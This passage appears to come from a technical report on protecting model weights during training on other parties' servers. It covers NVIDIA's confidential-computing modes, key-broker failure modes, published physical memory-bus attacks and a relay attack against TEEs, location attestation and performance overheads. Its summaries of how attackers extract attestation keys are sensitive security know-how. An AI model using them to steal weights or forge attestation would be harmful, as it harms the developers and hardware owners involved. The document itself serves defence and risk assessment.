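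In a June conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, outlined how attestation has to change for such a rack. A verifier must treat dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system, which NVIDIA does with what the engineers call a multi-node solution. They also listed problems that NVIDIA hasn't solved alone. Manufacturers implement attestation inconsistently, the standards for writing policies have gaps, and separate components still have to be bound together firmly enough to prevent relay and substitution attacks. A developer should take these problems seriously because the vendor itself reports them.

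The rack design protects only what is inside a single rack. In the example run, the sites would still connect over the internet, and the developer's broker would have to check each one and give it the keys for encrypted connections to the others. One Vera Rubin rack holds more GPUs than the 64 in the example run (eight sites with eight each), so a developer who could get one could keep the whole run in a single protected system and avoid the internet.

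### Confidential Bare Metal

On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, a mode for developers who want to run their models on other companies' servers. "Bare metal" means the software runs directly on the server, without a virtual machine underneath. Sina reported that the mode relies on hardware isolation, cryptographic attestation and access controls, and that the developer manages the software.

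NVIDIA now offers three modes. NVIDIA's documentation sets out who controls and trusts what in each.

| Mode | What the developer controls | What protection still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential Bare Metal | the whole server and all its software | the developer's own host software and administrators |
| Confidential Virtual Machines | a virtual machine | correct deployment settings |
| Confidential Containers | packaged programs on a cluster | an enforced policy on what may run, and separate control of the cluster |

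Confidential Bare Metal excludes the infrastructure's owner from the trusted group while the software is running. In the example run that owner is the contributor, so the mode suits the developer's problem. The contributor would hand over the entire server and supply the building, electricity and network connection, much as a commercial data centre does. The developer's administrators could log in and read the weights, so the developer would have to screen them and limit their access, as it would in its own data centre.

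A virtual machine suits a contributor who wants to keep its own operating system and monitoring tools on the server. The host's operating system stays outside the trusted area, so that area contains less software. But the contributor then sets up the hardware, starts the virtual machine and can stop it at any time, so the developer has more settings to check.

Among NVIDIA's partners for these modes, the AI company Cohere plans to use Confidential Bare Metal in a service that hosts its models, and Google Cloud is adding support on some of its Blackwell servers. CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale support NVIDIA's confidential computing more broadly. This support makes it easier to rent a protected server from a cloud provider, but it does much less for a university with an older cluster. With all three modes, it remains unresolved what an owner with tools and time could do to the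 chips themselves.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

A developer with many partners needs a standard way to specify which machines may open its model. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in TEEs, proposed the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). The developer signs a list of conditions, such as which hardware and software are acceptable, and the weights stay encrypted until a machine shows that it meets them. If the conditions change, the developer can withdraw access. The exchange with the key broker follows the steps above, from the single-use challenge to the encrypted key. WCM requires a GPU report only if the developer includes one in the conditions.

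OPAQUE designed WCM for customers who want to run a developer's model on their own infrastructure. Training would demand more of it because the weights change every round. The developer would probably attach the conditions to the broker's keys, since a signed document for each new version would be cumbersome.

WCM is a developer preview with a written specification, a Python software kit and 91 public tests. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Those runs are stronger evidence than the public tests, but only OPAQUE has reported them.

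Pogorelec points out that the public demonstration is much more limited. The broker and the protected program run together as one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation reports and a placeholder key. The 91 tests check the protocol's logic against made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing all 91 shows that the code follows the protocol's rules, but not that a real B200 server would pass, that eight GPUs could prove they belong together, or that the broker would refuse a GPU with its protection switched off. The developer has to test those things on the actual machines.

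WCM also can't detect a stolen signing key. If an attacker extracts a key from a genuine chip and uses it to sign forged reports, the signatures are valid, and the broker can't distinguish these reports from real ones until the manufacturer revokes the certificate. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers to published research on physical attacks.

### Common failures

Some faults stop a site from training, so someone notices within minutes. Other faults make the broker release the key when it shouldn't, and training continues as normal.

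| Fault | Effect | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A site's firmware is older than the approved version | the broker withholds the key | one site fails while the others start; the log gives the mismatched value |
| Firmware 1.6.0 on an eight-GPU H100 server | a GPU may disappear during start-up | the program finds seven GPUs |
| Someone resets a GPU's "ready" setting to 0 after the check | the driver won't load | training can't start until the site resets the whole virtual machine |
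| The approved list still includes flawed firmware | the broker releases the key | nothing, unless the developer compares its list with the manufacturer's security notices |
| The broker checks only the CPU | the weights go to unprotected GPUs | the log contains no GPU reports |
| The broker accepts any genuine machine, whatever it runs | an altered program gets the key | the log contains measurements that the developer never approved |
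| The broker accepts old challenges | a saved report works again | the same challenge appears twice in the log |
| The revocation service is down and the broker carries on | a chip with a stolen key gets through | the log has gaps where the service's answers should be |

The GPU check is easy to omit, because the CPU and GPU have separate reports and a system can work perfectly with only the CPU's. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI Deployment Guide*, which explains how to train a model jointly across several sites, treats GPU protection as optional. That may be reasonable for hospitals whose data stay in the CPU's memory until a small model needs them. But in the example run, all 72 billion weights would be in unprotected GPU memory without it.

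The broker releases keys too broadly when the developer writes loose rules to get a difficult site working and then forgets to tighten them. The developer can guard against one form of this mistake by setting the broker to refuse every request until someone has registered an approved software image. Limiting each key to one site and one round would also reduce the damage from a bad rule.

Before sending out any real weights, the developer should test its broker with a dummy file. It could switch off protection on one GPU, change a single line in the approved image, replay yesterday's report, and have a server outside the group request a key. The broker should refuse all four requests. The developer needs to repeat the tests whenever it changes the rules, because approving a firmware version for one site may also let in every other machine that runs it.

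## What an owner with physical access can do to protected hardware

A key broker trusts an attestation report because only a genuine chip should be able to sign it. In 2025, two teams of university researchers showed that someone who can open a server can use cheap equipment to copy the key that signs these reports, or to read the protected data directly. In the example run, the contributor is best placed to open the server.

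### Why encrypted memory can still leak

A server keeps most of a running program's data in memory modules, which plug into slots near the processor. The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before sending them to memory, so anyone who taps the connection between the two, called the *memory bus*, sees only ciphertext.

Encrypted memory reveals more if writing the same data again produces the same ciphertext. Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects a single program, first ran on PCs, where its encryption mixed in a value that changed with every write. The PC version could protect at most 512 MB of memory. Servers needed up to 1 TB, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) traces the weaker encryption in server chips to that increase. These chips mix in only the memory address, so the same data at the same address produce the same ciphertext every time, as long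 as the encryption key stays the same (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*). Cryptographers call this *deterministic* encryption.

Suppose a program writes a yes-or-no answer to the same address four times, and an eavesdropper on the bus sees the ciphertexts 7F, C2, C2, 7F. The eavesdropper can't decrypt them but can tell that the answer changed on the second write and changed back on the fourth. An eavesdropper who knows that the program always starts with "yes" can work out all four answers.

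Real ciphertext blocks are 16 bytes long, so the trick works only on data that can take few values. A block of model weights holds eight 16-bit numbers, and an eavesdropper has little hope of guessing all eight. Cryptographic keys are also random, but they are more exposed because signing software often processes a key in small pieces and fetches one of a few prepared values for each. An eavesdropper who recognises these values learns the key. Weights may also be vulnerable. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted them by studying ciphertext.

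### Three attacks on the processor

Eavesdropping on memory used to look expensive. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues worked out which memory addresses a protected program was using (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Chuang and colleagues quote a cost of about $170,000 for that kind of setup. The 2025 attacks cost far less. Each uses an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

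| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Georgia Tech, Purdue | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC |
| Server memory | DDR4 (older) | DDR4 | DDR5 (current) |
| What the interposer does | listens | redirects memory addresses | listens |
| Cost of equipment | – | under €50 | under $1,000 |
| Protection broken | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

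WireTap's interposer only records traffic. The researchers used the repeated ciphertexts to extract SGX attestation keys, and told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone with such a key could pose as genuine SGX hardware while running the code without SGX's protection.

Battering RAM actively interferes with memory, using a module that KU Leuven says costs under 50 euros. The module behaves normally while the server starts, so the processor's start-up check for this kind of tampering finds nothing. When the attacker flips a switch, the module redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reported that this lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. According to Intel, an attacker can use the method to read and write SGX-protected memory at will.

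Neither attack worked on DDR5, the type of memory in most servers that a developer would want for training. NVIDIA's list of supported hardware pairs its H100 with two Intel processor families, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids, and both use DDR5. The TEE.fail attack of October 2025 does work on DDR5. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists both families among the affected processors.

Chuang and colleagues recovered the key that certifies an Intel machine as genuine, on which all SGX and TDX attestation depends. They did this by observing a single signing operation on a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With the key, they could sign a report for any software running unprotected on any processor.

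On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from encryption software running inside a confidential virtual machine, but they don't report copying the key that AMD's chip uses for attestation. Sakurai notes that Intel's attestation keys sit in main memory, where an eavesdropper can reach them. An owner with an AMD server would have to target secrets inside the virtual machine. In the example run, an obvious one is the private transport key that decrypts the weights' key. Zen 5's ciphertext hiding feature stops the host's software from reading the encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop a device on the bus from doing so.

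Chuang and colleagues also attacked systems in use. One was Secret, a blockchain whose participants all share a master key. The researchers took a private key from one participant's machine and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network. A data-parallel training run has the same weakness, because every machine holds a full copy of the model.

### What happened to the GPU

None of the three attacks broke a GPU. Chuang and colleagues obtained a valid NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer and presented it as their own. Their machine then passed the check for NVIDIA's confidential computing while running its workload with no protection. SecurityWeek wrote that the stolen keys could compromise NVIDIA's system, which is true of the system as a whole, but the GPU's report was genuine. The attack worked because nothing reliably tied that GPU to the CPU, whose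 report was forged.

This is the relay attack that NVIDIA's engineers warned about, and it would work against the example run if the broker accepted separate reports from the CPU and GPU. The owner would send a forged CPU report and a borrowed GPU report. The broker would then release the weights' key to an ordinary program, and the owner could copy all 144 GB. Asking for a new report in every 76-minute round wouldn't help, because the owner could forge each one.

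Attacking the GPU itself would be harder. Its memory sits inside the same package as the processor, under dense layers of wiring. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's design by IBM Research and Ohio State University, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) consider opening the package and probing the memory technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. But the data in GPU memory are unencrypted while the GPU works on them, so their protection depends on the packaging and on a firewall that blocks the host.

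An owner who controls the confidential virtual machine doesn't need to open the GPU to get the weights. They pass through the virtual machine on their way to the GPU, and the machine's driver negotiates the keys that encrypt the connection. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

### Why the chip makers don't count this as a flaw

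The makers had excluded such attacks from their security guarantees before anyone carried them out. Intel said in 2021 that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access and does not protect against altered or replayed data. It did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and on 28 October 2025 it said that TEE.fail did not change its position. AMD said the same day, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

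As Gu and colleagues describe its threat model, NVIDIA's design is meant to withstand an attacker who eavesdrops on the connection between CPU and GPU, replaces the GPU's firmware or pulls the card out of the server. The threat model excludes attacks that open the chip package. The design also relies on the CPU's TEE to protect everything on the CPU side of the connection, so the GPU's protection is subject to the weakness that Intel and AMD decline to fix.

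Excluding physical attacks makes sense in a cloud data centre, partly because an attacker who breaks in over the network can't install a circuit board. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, points out that the company housing the server usually also runs the *hypervisor*, the software that manages its virtual machines. AMD assumes that this company might attack through the software but won't attack the hardware. A cloud provider can support this assumption by keeping the technicians who open servers apart from the administrators who control the software, filming the server rooms, and limiting who knows which machine a customer is using.

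In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) rejects the exclusion of physical access, calling it "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". That is too strong for someone who rents a server from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers or a curious administrator, but it is right about untrusted compute, where the contributor both owns and administers the server.

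Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain projects that let anyone with a valid attestation report join, wherever their machine is. An open training run would admit contributors in much the same way. The equipment also fits the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest category of attacker, although the attack probably takes more skill than attackers in that category would have. The researchers had to work out for themselves how Intel's processor spreads its data across the memory modules, but they say a hobbyist could carry out the attack with second-hand parts.

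### Stronger memory encryption

The most direct fix would be memory encryption that produces a different ciphertext each time data is written. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't add this to existing processors through an update, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Intel's newer Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids chips have a mode that checks the integrity of encrypted memory. Intel says this mode gives additional protection against address redirection, the technique behind Battering RAM. It doesn't stop a device that only reads memory traffic, and the TEE.fail attack worked on Emerald Rapids.

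Arm, which designs processors that other companies build, has a more ambitious threat model. The one for its confidential-computing architecture explicitly includes attackers who probe memory, according to *CCX* (2026), a paper on running SGX programs on Arm chips. By default, the architecture uses a single encryption key for all protected virtual machines. An extension allows separate keys for different regions, but no available hardware supports it yet. Sakurai found no production hardware for the architecture and had to test on an emulator. Chuang and colleagues tested only Intel and AMD processors, so their results don't show how the NVIDIA-designed CPUs in the Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin racks would fare.

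### Proving where a machine stands

Since no one can mount these attacks from a distance, a developer could admit only machines in buildings it trusts. An ordinary attestation report doesn't contain a location. Sakurai proposes to add one through the chip's unique identification number:

1. A trustworthy organisation, such as a cloud provider, reads the number from each of its servers and signs a certificate for it.
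2. When a server asks for a key, the developer checks its attestation report in the usual way.
3. The developer then checks that the number in the report, or in the chip maker's certificate, matches the one in the organisation's certificate.

A contributor who has extracted a key from a home server can't pose as the cloud provider, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that server's number. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

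| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | State in 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | a cloud provider registered with AMD | in AMD's firmware specification | AMD servers only; not meant for other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | the owner | first tools released; draft data format | Intel servers only |
| TEE Anchor | any organisation | public prototype | depends on the organisation's own security |
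| Data Center Execution Assurance | a cloud provider, through a security chip (TPM) on the server | research proposal | adds the TPM's weaknesses; a check takes 300 to 550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | several organisations, by majority vote | shared register | costly to add machines |

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) gives the draft format for Intel's scheme. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool that reads a server's identification numbers. The proposal that uses a TPM comes from *Proof of Cloud* (2025).

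These schemes do little when a contributor keeps servers in its own building. A university could truthfully certify that a server is in its machine room, but the developer is worried about what the university's staff might do there. The developer can instead use the schemes to exclude such places. In the example run, it could require all eight partners to keep their servers in guarded data centres run by somebody else, and check this at every key release. The partners would still own or pay for the hardware, but they could no longer use machines on their own premises.

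Moving a server into a guarded building also doesn't undo earlier tampering. If a contributor extracts an Intel server's key at home and then sends the server to a data centre, the stolen key carries the same identification number as the newly certified machine. Sakurai excludes this case from the threat model and suggests resetting a server's attestation data when it arrives, using a function Intel provides. The developer would be safer with servers that went straight from the manufacturer to the data centre.

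### Guards and tamper detection

The developer could instead secure the contributor's building. RAND's SL3 already includes guards who don't work for the building's owner, and they could stop the owner's staff from opening the servers. Eight small sites would need eight sets of guards for about 64 GPUs in total, which would all fit in a single rented room.

Tamper detection is cheaper. The developer's inspector could check each server for interposers, seal its case and attach a sensor that reports if someone opens it. The Proof of Cloud Alliance uses tamper-evident radio tags as one way of registering a machine. An owner would normally have to switch a server off to fit an interposer, and switching it off wipes the keys from its memory. If the sensor reported the opening at once, the broker could refuse to give the machine new keys. The broker would have to treat a sensor that stops reporting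 as a sign of tampering, because the owner controls the power and the network and could use either to stop its reports.

A sealed case with tamper sensors makes an attack harder, but nobody seems to have tested how well the sensors work against an owner who has the server for months and could practise on an identical one first. In a vetted group, the risk of detection might deter a university or company with a reputation to lose, but an anonymous volunteer who trips the alarm loses only their place in the training run.

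### An attack that needs no hardware

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) reported a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers ran their own code on the processor's security chip, then read out the secret seed from which AMD derives the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with the seed could presumably sign a false report for that processor, even one that lists the latest firmware.

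The attack removes the main protection a guarded building offers, since an administrator can run software without opening the server. Milan is also one of the processors that NVIDIA supports for the H100, so a developer should take it off the approved list, even for servers in data centres. The attack applies to one older generation, and AMD's later processors may not have the same flaws. But a developer can't assume that only physical attacks remain to be found.

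### What outsiders could learn about NVIDIA's design

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how its GPU protection works. Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the rest on a server with H100 GPUs and AMD processors. They modified the open parts of NVIDIA's software, recorded what passed between the virtual machine and the GPU, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They found six paths along which data cross this connection, and the host can watch the connection.

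| Path | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Management commands | contents encrypted, but queue headers readable; an attacker could reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the GPU's control processor | encrypted; the time taken distinguishes large transfers from small ones |
| Reports of memory errors | encrypted; the host can see when a new report arrives |
| Shared CPU–GPU memory | mostly encrypted; the queue that sets up the channel is exposed, but the GPU checks signatures on its commands |
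| Wiping GPU memory | commands signed but readable; completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs | unknown |

The leaks on the first five paths would reveal something about the timing of the training to a site's owner, such as when the program starts a task or frees memory, but they don't expose the weights. The unprotected completion signals look the most troubling because a forged signal might make the driver treat an unfinished wipe as complete, though Gu and colleagues did not demonstrate a theft this way. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

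CUDA carries the weights, the training data and the program. Its driver is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could see which encryption keys it requested but not how it used them. They assume it encrypts the data before sending it, as the design requires. This is the most important path for the example run, and the evidence that it is protected comes mainly from NVIDIA.

The firmware of the GPU's security processors is secret, so Gu and colleagues had to infer what each processor does. They also tried to read the GPU's control registers, the settings through which a host normally manages the card. With protection on, the firewall returned zeros for 99.78% of about 4.2 million reads, but 1,042 locations still gave a value. NVIDIA doesn't document most of these registers, and the researchers ask the company to explain why they remain visible.

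The tests covered one H100 at a time, because the server didn't yet support several GPUs in one protected machine. An owner who could tap the unencrypted links between H100s might see the intermediate results of training. The B200s in the example run encrypt their links, but nobody outside NVIDIA seems to have examined the B200's protection as closely as Gu and colleagues examined the H100's.

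## Estimating the slowdown from confidential computing

A developer that accepts the remaining risks of protected hardware still needs to know how much the protection slows training. Published slowdowns range from about 10% to more than 80-fold, depending on how often data leave a chip. The highest figures come from a study that imitated NVIDIA's protection in software.

### Where the time goes

Calculation inside the GPU runs at almost normal speed, because the data in its own memory aren't encrypted. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a post by a company that sells confidential cloud computing, reports that a B300 multiplied matrices, which is most of the work in training, at 99.8% of its normal speed. A test of the GPU's memory ran at 91% of normal speed.

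Delays arise when data or commands cross from one chip to another. Normally a GPU reads the server's main memory directly. In protected mode it can't touch the memory of the confidential virtual machine, so data take a detour, which Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper:

1. The CPU encrypts the data inside the virtual machine.
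2. It places the encrypted copy in a shared area of main memory, called a *bounce buffer*.
3. The GPU fetches the copy, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it in its own memory.

Data going from the GPU to the CPU take the same route in reverse.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the speed of this encrypted path on a server with eight B200s. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor of the technology. The path carried about 10 GB/s in their best test and 3.5 GB/s in another comparison, against 51.6 GB/s without protection. One CPU core does the encryption for each GPU, and using 16 threads instead cut the speed into the GPU from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s.

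The slowdown also depends on the kind of memory a program uses. Programs normally use "pinned" memory for fast transfers. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports that on a B300, confidential computing cut pinned memory's transfer speed from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s, while ordinary memory still reached 15 GB/s. A training program tuned for normal servers may therefore use the slower kind of memory without anyone noticing.

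Protection also affects the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU and the traffic between GPUs. The figures below are for B200s and come from Asad and Grunseid.

| Crossing | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Data from CPU to GPU | 51.6 GB/s | 3.5 to 10 GB/s |
| One command from CPU to GPU | 3.5 microseconds | 15.7 microseconds |
| Large transfers between GPUs over NVLink | full speed | 11 to 18% slower |
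| One small write from GPU to GPU | 3.7 microseconds | 14.5 microseconds |
| Adding up numbers inside the NVLink switch | available | disabled |

The extra time per command rose to about 31 microseconds when all eight GPUs shared one virtual machine. At that rate, 10,000 commands would add only about 0.3 seconds to the example run's 40-second step. Programs that send many tiny commands slow down far more. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long. The slowdown fell to 4% when the program recorded the whole sequence on the GPU beforehand and started it with a single command.

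The last row of the table matters for training because GPUs constantly add up one another's results. In a normal server the NVLink switch can do the adding. Blackwell's design doesn't give the switch access to readable data, so the GPUs have to exchange the numbers and add them up themselves.

Encryption may not be the main reason confidential computing slows exchanges between GPUs. Verma and Drean found that each small exchange took an extra 10 to 15 microseconds on Blackwell chips, which encrypt NVLink traffic, and an extra 9 to 13 on the older H200, which doesn't. They suspect that NVIDIA's closed firmware adds a fixed set-up delay to each exchange. If they are right, a program that sends a few large messages will lose much less time than one that sends many small ones.

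### A study that imitated the protection

The largest published slowdowns come from the University of Southern California. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, trained six image and language models with a full copy of the model on each GPU in a server. At every step the GPUs had to add up their gradients, using a method called *ring all-reduce*:

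1. Each of n GPUs cuts its gradient into n pieces.
2. The GPUs pass pieces around a ring, and each adds its own numbers to the piece it receives. After n − 1 passes, every GPU holds the finished total for one piece.
3. The GPUs pass the finished pieces around the ring. After another n − 1 passes, every GPU has the complete total.

With protection on, each GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives in every pass. Over the 2(n − 1) passes, that makes 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations. A program usually sends its gradient in instalments while it is still computing the rest, so if there are k instalments the number of operations per step is

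4k(n − 1)

On four GPUs, the image model ResNet-50 needs 5 instalments and 60 operations. The language model GPT-2-XL, which has a gradient of about 6 GB, needs 142 instalments and 1,704 operations.

On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long with protection as without it, on average across the six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. On eight GPUs, it took 16 times as long on average and 81.8 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Without protection, exchanging gradients took at most 2.6% of GPT-2-XL's step time.

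Training GPT-2-XL at the default setting used 145 messages of about 44 MB each. Lee and colleagues then raised the message size to about 430 MB. This cut the number of messages to 9, and each message had only 1.6 times the protection overhead. Total protection overhead fell by 90%, and the slowdown on four GPUs fell to 3.03-fold. The published figures don't quite agree, because the paper also reports that the change made protected training 7.3 times faster, which would reduce the slowdown from 41.6-fold to only 5.7-fold.

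All of these multi-GPU figures come from an emulation of NVIDIA's protection. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers that let several protected GPUs train together in one virtual machine, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs. On a single H100, language models' training times under the emulation differed from those under the real protection by 1.3% on average. But a single GPU has no other GPU to exchange gradients with, so this test could not check the emulated encryption of gradient exchanges, which caused nearly all of the slowdown.

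The emulation also matches neither the H100 nor the B200. Lee and colleagues knew that H100s leave NVLink traffic unencrypted and deliberately assumed stricter protection. B200s encrypt that traffic while keeping most of their bandwidth. The 8.68-fold and 41.6-fold figures are therefore unsuitable for planning. The finding about message size is more useful because it agrees with the fixed overhead per exchange that Verma and Drean saw on real chips.

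### Training on real protected servers

Asad and Grunseid measured training on real hardware, using the same server and disks with the protection on and then off. They trained two of their company's models, splitting each across all eight B200s. One had 41 billion parameters, and the other was a *mixture-of-experts* model with about 43 billion, which uses only some of its parts for each token.

With confidential computing, the mixture-of-experts model took 2.40 seconds per step instead of 2.16, an increase of 11%. The ordinary model took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, an increase of 13%, when it calculated with 16-bit numbers. When it used FP8, an 8-bit format that chips can process faster, its step time rose from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds, an increase of 24%. The paper's summary of "10 to 13%" leaves out the FP8 result.

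They explain the FP8 result by saying that faster calculation shortens each step, so communication takes up a larger share of it. Their own timings don't support this, because even without protection the FP8 step was slightly longer than the 16-bit one. Until someone explains the result, 16-bit calculation is the safer choice. This concern doesn't apply to the example run's 8-bit updates, because the sites round the numbers only for sending.

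Asad and Grunseid also attribute the whole 10 to 13% to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. Lower bandwidth alone probably can't explain it. The speed at which the GPUs added up their results fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, so the same exchange would take about 19% longer. For that to lengthen the whole step by 13%, the GPUs would have to spend about 70% of their time exchanging data. Fixed delays per exchange and per command probably contribute too. If so, better software could recover some of the lost speed.

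These experiments differed from those of Lee and colleagues in several ways. The B200s used NVIDIA's own encryption, while the emulation ran on the GPUs' general-purpose processors. GPT-2-XL is also much smaller than the 41-billion-parameter model, and Lee and colleagues could fit only one passage at a time on each GPU, so their GPUs did little calculation between exchanges. The GPUs training the larger model calculated for many seconds per step. Nobody has run the same model both ways, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap between the results.

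The example run is much closer to Asad and Grunseid's tests. A 72-billion-parameter model and AdamW's running averages take up about 860 GB at 32 bits per number, far more than one B200's 183 GB, so each site would have to split the model across its eight GPUs, as Asad and Grunseid did. Lee and colleagues also split a model, GPT-2-XL, across two GPUs, and even in their emulation the slowdown was only 21%.

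### What other vendors have measured

Verma and Drean fine-tuned two published models on eight-GPU servers, once with confidential computing and once without, and took the median speed over 80 to 100 steps. Confidential computing reduced throughput, the amount of text processed per second, by 18 to 32%. This is a larger slowdown than Asad and Grunseid found, even though Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which hosts AI models inside TEEs and would benefit from reporting a small one.

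A percentage loss of throughput is smaller than the percentage increase in running time it causes. For example, a site that processes 32% less text per second takes 48% longer to finish. The table therefore converts every result to the running time of a protected run relative to an unprotected one.

| Study | GPUs | Training | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | four, emulated protection | GPT-2-XL, default messages | 41.6 |
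| Lee and colleagues | four, emulated protection | GPT-2-XL, larger messages | 3.03 |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s | 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 1.11 |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s | 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 1.13 |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s | 41 billion parameters, FP8 | 1.24 |
| Verma and Drean | eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 1.22 |
| Verma and Drean | eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 1.48 |
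| Verma and Drean | eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 1.27 |
| Verma and Drean | eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 1.42 |

LoRA fine-tuning does less calculation per step but needs much the same commands and transfers, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of each step. Pretraining with long steps should therefore slow down less than fine-tuning. Llama 3.3 70B is close in size to the example run's model, and its slowdown of 1.27 is probably a cautious estimate for that run. A range of 1.1 to 1.3 seems reasonable, though it rests on tests by two companies, one of which, Tinfoil, ran each setting only once.

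Phala and NVIDIA have not published training results. Phala reports matrix and transfer speeds, but it tested complete models only on inference. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, found a throughput loss of 1 to 7.5% on a B300 server, also for inference. That range is not a reliable estimate for training, where GPUs exchange far more data.

### Sites with more than one server

All the training results above come from single servers. A site with 16 or 64 GPUs normally needs several servers, and GPUs in different servers must exchange data over a fast local network. In an ordinary cluster, a feature called *GPUDirect RDMA* lets the network card read and write GPU memory directly, without involving the CPU.

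Confidential computing blocks this shortcut. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with the protected mode. The network card is outside the trusted area, so the GPU blocks it from reading the data. Asad and Grunseid describe the remaining route, in which data go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to the other GPU. Both transfers between GPU and CPU use the encrypted path, at 3.5 to 10 GB/s per GPU, whereas the direct links between servers in a large cluster carry tens of gigabytes per second.

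Nobody seems to have published a measurement of protected training across several servers, and Asad and Grunseid explicitly left it out. Any figure for a protected multi-server cluster is therefore calculated from single-server speeds. Lee and colleagues expect the CPU's encryption to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs, but did not test this. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack may avoid that bottleneck for up to 72 GPUs, because NVLink connects the whole rack.

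#### The planned remedy

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard for bringing a device such as a GPU inside a confidential virtual machine's trusted area. The virtual machine first checks the device, then allows it to read and write protected memory directly. A companion standard, IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), encrypts the connection using hardware at each end. With both in place, the CPU no longer has to encrypt data in software or copy it through a bounce buffer. If the network card also supports TDISP, it could exchange data with the GPU directly again.

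For this to work, the CPU and GPU must both support TDISP, and any switch between them must be able to pass the encrypted traffic through, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. They describe it as a future option for the B100 and B200. In June 2026 Asad and Grunseid reported that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for a system like theirs, and Verma and Drean were still waiting for software such as the Linux operating system to support it. Contributors whose servers have older CPUs might need to replace them.

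TDISP would make protected training faster but would not stop TEE.fail and similar attacks, which tap the CPU's memory bus rather than its connection to the GPU.

### Synchronising the example run

The example run's sites don't need fast links between servers, since each has a single server with eight GPUs. Its updates still have to leave the GPUs through the encrypted path before they can go out over the internet. For a 72 GB update this takes

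72 GB ÷ 10 GB/s = 7.2 seconds

at the higher speed, and 72 ÷ 3.5 = 20.6 seconds at the lower one. The same update then takes 576 seconds over the 1 Gbit/s link. Encryption on the way out of the GPU adds at most 4% to the sending time. Bringing the averaged update back into the GPUs takes another 7 to 21 seconds.

The real delay could be shorter. Each GPU has its own encrypted path, so if the eight GPUs each sent an eighth of the update at the same time, the transfer would take 1 to 3 seconds. The program could also start sending the first part over the internet while the rest was still leaving the GPU. The delay could be longer if the program rounded the numbers to 8 bits on the CPU, because the unrounded update would have to leave the GPU first. At 32 bits, that update is 288 GB and would take 29 to 82 seconds over a single path.

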